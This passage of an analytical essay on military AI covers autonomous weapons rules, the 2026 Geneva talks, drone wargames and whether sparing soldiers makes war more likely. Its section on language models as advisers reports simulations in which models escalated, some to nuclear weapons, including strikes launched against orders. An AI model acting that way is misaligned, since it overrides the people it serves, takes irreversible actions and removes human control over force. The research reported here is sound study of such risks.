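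Removing emotion from the decision to fire also removes pity. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell held his fire when he saw an enemy soldier running half-dressed, partly because the man was holding up his trousers. Programmers could write a rule to spare soldiers who surrender, but they would probably not have anticipated this case.

Where remote operation is possible, robots should be compared with an operator who has time to wait, rather than with soldiers on the battlefield as Arkin does. Suppose a frightened soldier entering a building wrongly shoots 5% of the people he meets, a remote operator 2% and an autonomous robot 3%. The autonomous robot is better than the soldier but worse than the operator. Now suppose the link fails in half of the buildings and soldiers have to go in instead. Operators and soldiers together then wrongly shoot an average of 3.5%, which is worse than the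 autonomous robot. With these invented numbers, autonomy does less harm once the link fails more than a third of the time. Nobody knows the real percentages, and they will differ between shooting down a missile over the sea and entering a family's kitchen. But Arkin's argument supports autonomy only where the link often fails and the machine has performed well in similar conditions, and elsewhere it mostly supports remote operation.

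### American rules on human judgement

The current American directive on autonomous weapons, the 2023 version of DoDD 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be reviewed to check that they meet this requirement.

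"Appropriate" is flexible for a good reason, since a ship's crew under missile attack cannot deliberate over each shot. But the phrase sets no minimum time for judgement and does not require the operator to have independent information. The campaigners' preferred phrase, "meaningful human control", sounds stricter, but it would also need these details before anyone could test a weapon against it. The directive mainly addresses designs that leave a person no chance to judge. It does little to help a tired reviewer in a headquarters, because it governs weapons, not software that proposes targets.

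In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. No updated version seems to be public. According to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. That makes it clearer whom to blame inside the armed forces, but leaves the armed forces to investigate themselves.

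The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new text describes current practice as a human in the loop who initiates actions. It also describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine adds that the speed of future wars and the progress of America's adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

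The doctrine also warns the military against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and states that automation is no replacement for human thinking. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. When Bloomberg asked for comment, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This can be true of present practice while the doctrine prepares for a different one. Neither the warnings nor the official's assurance specifies what a reviewer should check, or what to do when there is no time to check it.

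Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could address the lack of independent information by comparing each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flagging anything odd for a person to look at. Such a check might have flagged the school in Minab. It would rely on more AI, but it would give the reviewer a second source and a reason to consult it.

Other measures aim to reduce automation bias itself. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits. The declaration is not binding, but the West Point results give some reason to think such training could help.

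### The Red Cross proposals and the Geneva decision

The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It wants a binding treaty to limit the rest to certain kinds of target, a set area and time, and places without civilians, and to require that a person can step in and switch them off.

The ban on targeting people would be the simplest way to deal with the problem at the dugout, because no machine would have to decide whether a soldier was surrendering. It would not solve the problem completely, since a weapon that may attack vehicles could still hit a tank whose crew had just hung a white cloth from the turret. Limits on area and time would help with context, because a commander can know much more about one field for one hour than about a whole province for a week. The ban on unpredictable weapons matters for responsibility,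 because it is fairer to blame a commander for effects he could foresee.

Opponents can object that, if Arkin is right, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would also rule out a weapon that did so more accurately than soldiers. A treaty could allow for later review, but a ban will be much harder to introduce once armies have built such weapons. Anews reports that the UN human rights office has also warned that these weapons could reach armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them.

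States discussed rules for these weapons in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 1980 treaty already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts had agreed beforehand on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal status. After five days of talks, which ended early on 21 November, the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews.

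A majority of states supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Swiss reporting in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate says "develop". Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots put the number of states in favour of binding rules at 98 in its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Red Cross cites the 163 states that backed a UN resolution in October, but that resolution called for negotiating an instrument.

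The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both the praise and the criticism are reasonable. The decision commits states to produce a text, which they had not managed in more than ten years of talks. But the UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and one of the two countries that oppose binding rules is using drones on a huge scale in Ukraine.

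The decision itself remedies none of the weaknesses of human judgement until the experts finish their work. Their draft of May 2025, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, included measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias, so the final text may go beyond bans on particular weapons. It will probably leave out most decision-support systems, because a person approves each attack when those systems are used. Even a treaty with every limit the Red Cross wants on autonomous weapons would not by itself stop an analyst from approving a list of names after spending 20 seconds on each.

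## Whether fewer casualties make the use of force more likely

Rules on autonomous weapons limit how armies fight, but not how often governments send them to fight. Many critics of drones see the main danger there. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, describe the critics' fear that drones will make political leaders too willing to authorise wars. The reasoning applies to any machine that takes a soldier's place:

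1. Leaders sometimes hold back from using force because they expect their own soldiers to die.
2. Machines reduce the number of soldiers they expect to lose.
3. Leaders with machines will therefore use force in some cases where they would otherwise have held back.

The prediction that fewer casualties will make the use of force more likely is an objection to military AI only if the extra uses of force would mostly be bad. That may be true, but there are exceptions. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, the United States withdrew from Somalia, and the next spring it sent no troops to stop the genocide in Rwanda. Leaders with less fear of casualties might have saved many people there.

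### When only one cost falls

A leader who is considering an attack can weigh what it is likely to gain against four costs:

*net value = expected gain − (own casualties + money + retaliation + political cost)*

The expected gain is the value of success multiplied by its probability. Retaliation is the harm the enemy does in return, including to civilians at home. Political cost is opposition that would exist even if no soldier died, such as anger from allies or from voters who think the attack is wrong. No leader does this sum, and deaths and money have no common unit, but invented point values can show what happens when machines cut casualties by nine tenths and change nothing else.

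| Invented case | Expected gain | Own casualties | Money | Retaliation | Political cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid with soldiers | 50 | 30 | 10 | 15 | 5 | −10 |
| Raid with robots | 50 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 5 | +17 |
| Invasion with soldiers | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 20 | −100 |
| Invasion with robots | 100 | 6 | 40 | 80 | 20 | −46 |

The robots make the raid worthwhile. They save twice as many points in the invasion, but it still isn't worthwhile because the enemy can still do serious damage in return. For a raid of this kind, the threshold for force (how strong the reasons must be before leaders choose to use it) drops from 60 points to 33. Leaders would have sent soldiers on raids worth more than 60 points, as they did in the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, and they still reject raids worth less than 33. The argument is about raids worth between 33 and 60 points,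 and nobody knows how many of these there are.

The other numbers may change too. If robots are only 60% as likely as soldiers to succeed, the expected gain falls from 50 to 30 and the raid is no longer worthwhile (30 − 33 = −3). An enemy who cannot reach the soldiers may attack someone else, as Kahn expected in his paradox of riskless warfare, which would increase the harm from retaliation.

Most of the change comes from distance, as it does with soldiers' exposure, while AI affects the other costs. If better software lets fewer people run the robot raid, halving the money it needs, the threshold falls from 33 to 28. Remote operation then accounts for 27 points of the total 32-point fall. This split does not apply if jamming makes the raid impossible without autonomy.

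### Four decisions

Critics and defenders of drones often talk past each other because "using force" covers several decisions:

- *Starting a war.* The possible retaliation is large, so savings in soldiers' lives may matter less.
- *Ordering a limited strike.* The stakes are lower, and the risk to a few pilots or commandos may be what stops it.
- *Escalating after a loss.* A leader whose aircraft has just been shot down has to choose how to respond.
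- *Continuing a war.* Casualties build up over months, and with them the pressure to stop.

Machines could make one of these more likely and another less likely. Most experiments concern limited strikes or the response to a loss.

### Public support for drone strikes

One way casualties can affect decisions to use force is through voters. Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes: Does Reducing the Cost of Conflict Encourage War?*, tested this on more than 3,000 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read one of 12 randomly assigned versions of a mock news story about a planned American attack in Yemen, with about 300 people per version. The attackers were drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. Their aim was to hit militants who had attacked the United States, to punish a state that threatened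 oil shipments, to stop mass killings, or to save a government from violent overthrow.

Participants expected the fewest American casualties from using drones and the most from using ground troops. They also approved of drone attacks more than ground attacks for all four aims. They preferred drones to piloted aircraft for every aim except stopping mass killings, for which they preferred piloted aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke could not explain this exception.

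The differences were small. Average answers for all the versions lay between "somewhat approve" and "somewhat disapprove", neighbouring points on a four-point scale. Support differed about as much between drones and ground troops as it did between men and women. A shift of that size could matter when the public is closely divided. An extra five percentage points, for example, would turn 47% support into a majority, but not 35%. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that critics are right that drones increase support for using force, but have probably overstated by how much.

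Even this small effect may not come from the expectation of fewer casualties. People who read that the president has chosen drones may guess other things about the conflict, such as that the area is too dangerous for troops. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) reports three new versions of the experiment that removed the president's choice as a clue by leading participants to believe that the weather had determined whether drones or ground troops were used. Support for the attack then did not differ between drones and ground troops.

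This is a better test of whether sparing soldiers wins support by itself, and it suggests that the effect is weak or absent. It is less conclusive about actual politics, because real presidents choose drones for missions that suit drones, rather than having the weather decide, and voters may reasonably treat that choice as information about the mission. But if that information is what raises support, buying more drones will not make voters more supportive of missions for which drones are a poor choice.

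Voters are only one part of premise 1, so the weak result for them does not rule out a stronger effect on the leaders who decide whether to use force. Leaders may dread casualties for their own reasons, or may not have enough soldiers. They may also order a drone strike secretly, in which case public opinion hardly restrains them. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist whose war games are described below, cites research in which American presidents and national security officials, as well as the public, were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft.

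### When the enemy shoots down a drone

A government may also react more calmly to losing a drone than to losing a pilot. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested this in wargames with 28 people who had military experience, randomly divided into seven teams. He held the games at MIT Lincoln Labs and Harvard in the autumn of 2017 (Lin-Greenberg 2019, *Game of Drones*).

Each team played the staff of an American air operations centre. In the scenario, an invented country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died. The scenario was otherwise the same. The teams had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

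None of the teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike. They proposed measures such as a formal protest, fighter escorts for later flights, and a condemnation of Katunia at the United Nations. All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and two of them also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

Seven teams is a very small sample, but the three that lost crewed aircraft were the only ones to recommend strikes. If the same three teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they had lost, the chance that random assignment would give the crewed aircraft to exactly those three is 1 in 35, or about 3%, because there are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven.

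Note-takers recorded the teams' discussions. Teams that lost the drone joked about it, and one officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried about looking weak, more than Lin-Greenberg had expected, but most thought a strike would be too dangerous. A colonel on a team that lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Anger played some part, but all the teams mostly discussed how to prevent further attacks without starting a war.

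In the game, the aircraft carrying four people was also the more expensive one, at about $17 million for an MC-12 against about $4 million for a Predator, so the effect of losing the people cannot be separated from the effect of losing a more valuable aircraft. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 American officers about a similar scenario, in which the pilot of the crewed aircraft died, was captured or was rescued. The officers chose among five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. On average, they wanted a stronger response to the loss of the crewed aircraft than to the loss of the drone, even when the pilot survived. Deaths therefore do not fully explain the difference, and officers may see an attack on a crewed aircraft as an attack on people whether or not it kills them.

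Fighting may become more frequent even if each loss provokes less retaliation. In his doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) used other surveys and games, and the history of American and Israeli drones, to study the decision to deploy. He concludes that drones will make military confrontations more frequent, but that these are unlikely to escalate. In another game, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone than its crewed aircraft.

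These two effects work against each other. An air force might lose one crewed aircraft a year near a rival's border and have an 80% chance of retaliating, which averages 0.8 retaliatory strikes a year. If it switched to drones and flew more often, and the rival shot more freely, it might lose 12 a year. Even if it retaliated for only one loss in ten, it would average 1.2 strikes a year. With six losses, the average would be 0.6, fewer than before. Neither the games nor the surveys measured how many more flights and shootdowns to expect, so they cannot show which number of losses is more realistic.

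The restraint also has limits that matter for an army like Ukraine's. Lin-Greenberg expects it to weaken if a state loses so many drones that it can no longer carry out its missions. A brigade that depends on robots to bring water to a trench can't treat them as disposable. The game also involved an unarmed aircraft. If an armed robot kills enemy soldiers before it is lost, its owner may still show restraint, but the enemy has a reason to retaliate.

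### From games to real crises

Real incidents fit the idea fairly well. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a drone, reportedly Russian, that had strayed into its airspace. Moscow denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet and the pilot died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, struck a Turkish supply convoy and imposed sanctions.

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American naval drone that cost $130 million. President Trump approved strikes in return, then called them off, saying they would have killed about 150 people and been out of proportion to the loss of a drone. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that a crew would have made a big difference. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

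These cases are harder to interpret than the games. Governments choose where to send drones, and a drone over a border may be on a less important mission than a jet. Deaths also do not always lead to strikes. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing all 31 people on board, the United States sent a large naval force but did not attack. Trump's decision shows that expected deaths on the other side can also affect whether a government uses force. Players in a war game with an invented enemy probably find those deaths easier to ignore.

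Lin-Greenberg says that games cannot predict how a crisis will go, and that low stakes and short deadlines may make players take more risks than they would in reality. His teams were all American military personnel. A president might care more about voters than a major does, and a Chinese or Iranian staff might reason differently. Adding players would not by itself solve this, but more games would show how much the results vary. An article in War on the Rocks calls for researchers to run war games many times under controlled conditions, to get "beyond anecdote".

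Surveys reach many more people, but a respondent who has read a short scenario about Yemen does not have to consult allies or face soldiers' families. Surveys and games are therefore better at showing that a factor can influence a decision than at showing how often it will change what governments do. The historical record shows what governments did, but it cannot show whether events in 2015 would have gone differently with a drone in place of the jet.

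### Does autonomy change the calculation?

The drones in all these experiments had human pilots. No public experiment seems to have repeated Lin-Greenberg's comparison using autonomous weapons, so the evidence on them is more indirect.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey in nine countries about six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. In every country, people supported the lethal uses less than the others, and supported fully autonomous lethal use least. Support fell when the use described had no human oversight, and it fell further when the AI could kill. But average support for fully autonomous lethal use was below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom.

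For the threshold argument, this suggests that autonomy increases the political damage from an attack. In the hypothetical raid, an increase from 5 points to 10 would cancel the saving from cheaper software. But the participants were judging the technology in general. Someone who dislikes autonomous weapons might still accept them in a war that seems necessary, or might never learn whether a weapon was in autonomous mode.

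RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) raises a different worry. In a war game it describes, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended, the danger discussed earlier for automated forces that react to each other. RAND adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially signals that it wants to calm things down. For example, an enemy commander may pull his ships back a few kilometres to show that he wants to talk, but software that tracks only distance and weapons might treat the move only as a better chance to fire.

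The players also signaled resolve by changing their systems' autonomy settings. Switching a missile battery to automatic shows an opponent that it will respond to an attack even if its commanders lose their nerve. This can deter the opponent only if they know about the setting and believe it, and software is harder to observe than troop movements.

RAND's game also suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. An invader would have to kill some of the American soldiers stationed on an ally's border, and could then expect the United States to fight. Lin-Greenberg's results help explain why robots may deter less. If Americans treat the loss of a drone as minor, an invader may expect them to treat the loss of a robot garrison the same way. This restraint could therefore make a crisis more likely, even though it calms one that has already begun. However, RAND also reports that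 replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment, so its players did not necessarily see things this way.

RAND calls its report exploratory, and these lessons come from one game. Without a matching game in which people ran everything, it is hard to know how much of the escalation the machines caused. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 that included a comparison. The organisers randomly varied what players knew about how far a rival great power had adopted AI, and saw no effect on the players' strategies. Players mostly tried to combine diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools in either case. The two results are compatible, since machines that act within seconds can still disrupt a plan even if knowing that an opponent has AI may not change it much.

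### Language models as advisers

AI could also affect decisions about force by advising the leaders who make them. Its advice could change how they estimate the gains from using force and the retaliation that might follow, though this effect has little to do with casualties.

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five large language models play the leaders of eight imaginary nations over 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and occasionally as far as nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on people's ratings of its answers. All five models are now long out of date.

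Elbaum and Panter then repeated the simplest scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and slightly varied its settings and instructions. They ran each condition ten times and scored each action from −2, for moves such as starting peace talks, to 60, for a nuclear attack.

| Condition | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 6.37 | – |
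| Least random word choice | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think about risks and aims | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Under the original settings, each nation took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per game, or about six in total across eight nations and ten games. The instruction to consider de-escalation, under 50 words long, reduced this to zero. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

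Their experiment shows that the escalation was partly due to how researchers had set up the models. But a user who can make a model calmer with one sentence can presumably make it more aggressive the same way. The scores also don't measure whether the advice was good. An adviser who always recommended surrender would score very well, because the researchers did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims.

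Later results are less reassuring. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 newer models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. In simulations, some models launched nuclear strikes against orders, and models built to reason longer were not safer. Stronger models have since replaced these too. None of the simulations had a human leader who could reject the advice, so how well they apply to real decisions depends on whether officials check a model's advice.

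### Earlier weapons that saved soldiers

Defenders of drones reply that armies have always tried to lose fewer soldiers, and that nobody objects to body armour for encouraging war. Walsh and Schulzke's results partly support them, because Americans also preferred airstrikes from piloted aircraft to ground attacks. Drones therefore extend an effect that bombers already had.

The effect is not new, but it may still be harmful. NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999 is a plausible case of a war that low expected casualties made possible. President Clinton said on the first night that he did not intend to send ground troops to fight, and NATO might not have gone to war at all if a ground war had been the only option. Whether making the war possible counts against bombers depends on whether the war was right, which people still dispute.

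The comparison with bombers suggests that cheap drones will most affect governments without a modern air force, because their alternative is to send soldiers. The United States can already bomb most countries at little risk to its pilots, so using a drone reduces that risk only slightly. By 2022, according to Lin-Greenberg, more than 80 countries had aerial drones. Experiments on Americans may therefore miss the countries where drones most lower the threshold for using force.

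A RAND study for the US Air Force found that single technologies are rarely the main cause when deterrence fails, and that the greatest danger comes from several technologies working together. The table is consistent with this. With robots that only save soldiers, the invasion is still a bad idea, at −46 points. If other weapons also destroyed most of the enemy's missiles in the first hour, reducing the loss from retaliation from 80 points to 20, the invasion would be worth 14 points.

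### A defender short of soldiers

The war in Ukraine fits the threshold argument poorly. Russia started the war, and Ukraine's robots did not make the Ukrainian government more willing to start one. Ukraine is short of infantry, and the robots help it hold its positions. A ban on such machines for all armies, meant to make war less tempting, would have weakened the country that was attacked.

Russia's conduct also counts against premise 1. Its government sent soldiers into Ukraine and has kept fighting despite very heavy losses. A leader who pays little attention to casualties will not be much more tempted to use force by a machine that prevents them. The argument applies best to governments that fear their voters. If robots removed that fear, democracies would lose some of the caution that distinguishes them from other governments.

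Machines can also make an attack less attractive. Fujimoto and Benz describe deterrence as convincing a would-be attacker that the costs of an attack outweigh its benefits. Suppose an invader values a province at 300 points, expects costs of 120 and has a 50% chance of taking it. The expected gain is 150, which leaves 30 after costs. If the defender's drones and robots cut the chance to 30%, the expected gain falls to 90 and the invader expects a net loss of 30. But if the invader's own machines reduce its costs to 80, it expects a net gain of 10.

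The effect on peace depends partly on whether machines help more with taking ground or with holding it. In Ukraine they have so far seemed better at holding it. Drones make it deadly to move anywhere near the front, while robot assaults have had mixed results. This could change, especially if robots become able to cross broken ground without an operator. To deter an attack, a credible defence also has to exist before the war, when the attacker is deciding whether to invade. Ukraine had few of these machines when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022.

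Machines may also prolong wars. An army that runs out of infantry has to retreat or negotiate, but it can delay this by replacing some of its front-line troops with machines. Ukraine's Third Army Corps plans to replace a third of them. The delay may help a defender survive, but it can also let an invader keep fighting for territory it would otherwise have given up.

None of the surveys or games tests this, but a longer war could cancel out the saving in soldiers' lives. An army that loses 1,000 soldiers a month for 24 months loses 24,000. If robots cut its losses by 30%, it loses 700 a month, and the total passes 24,000 after a little over 34 months. If the robots prolong the war beyond that point, the army will lose more soldiers than it would have without them. Civilians may face the longer war without any drop in their monthly losses, because robots that spare the infantry do not by themselves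 protect a town from glide bombs.
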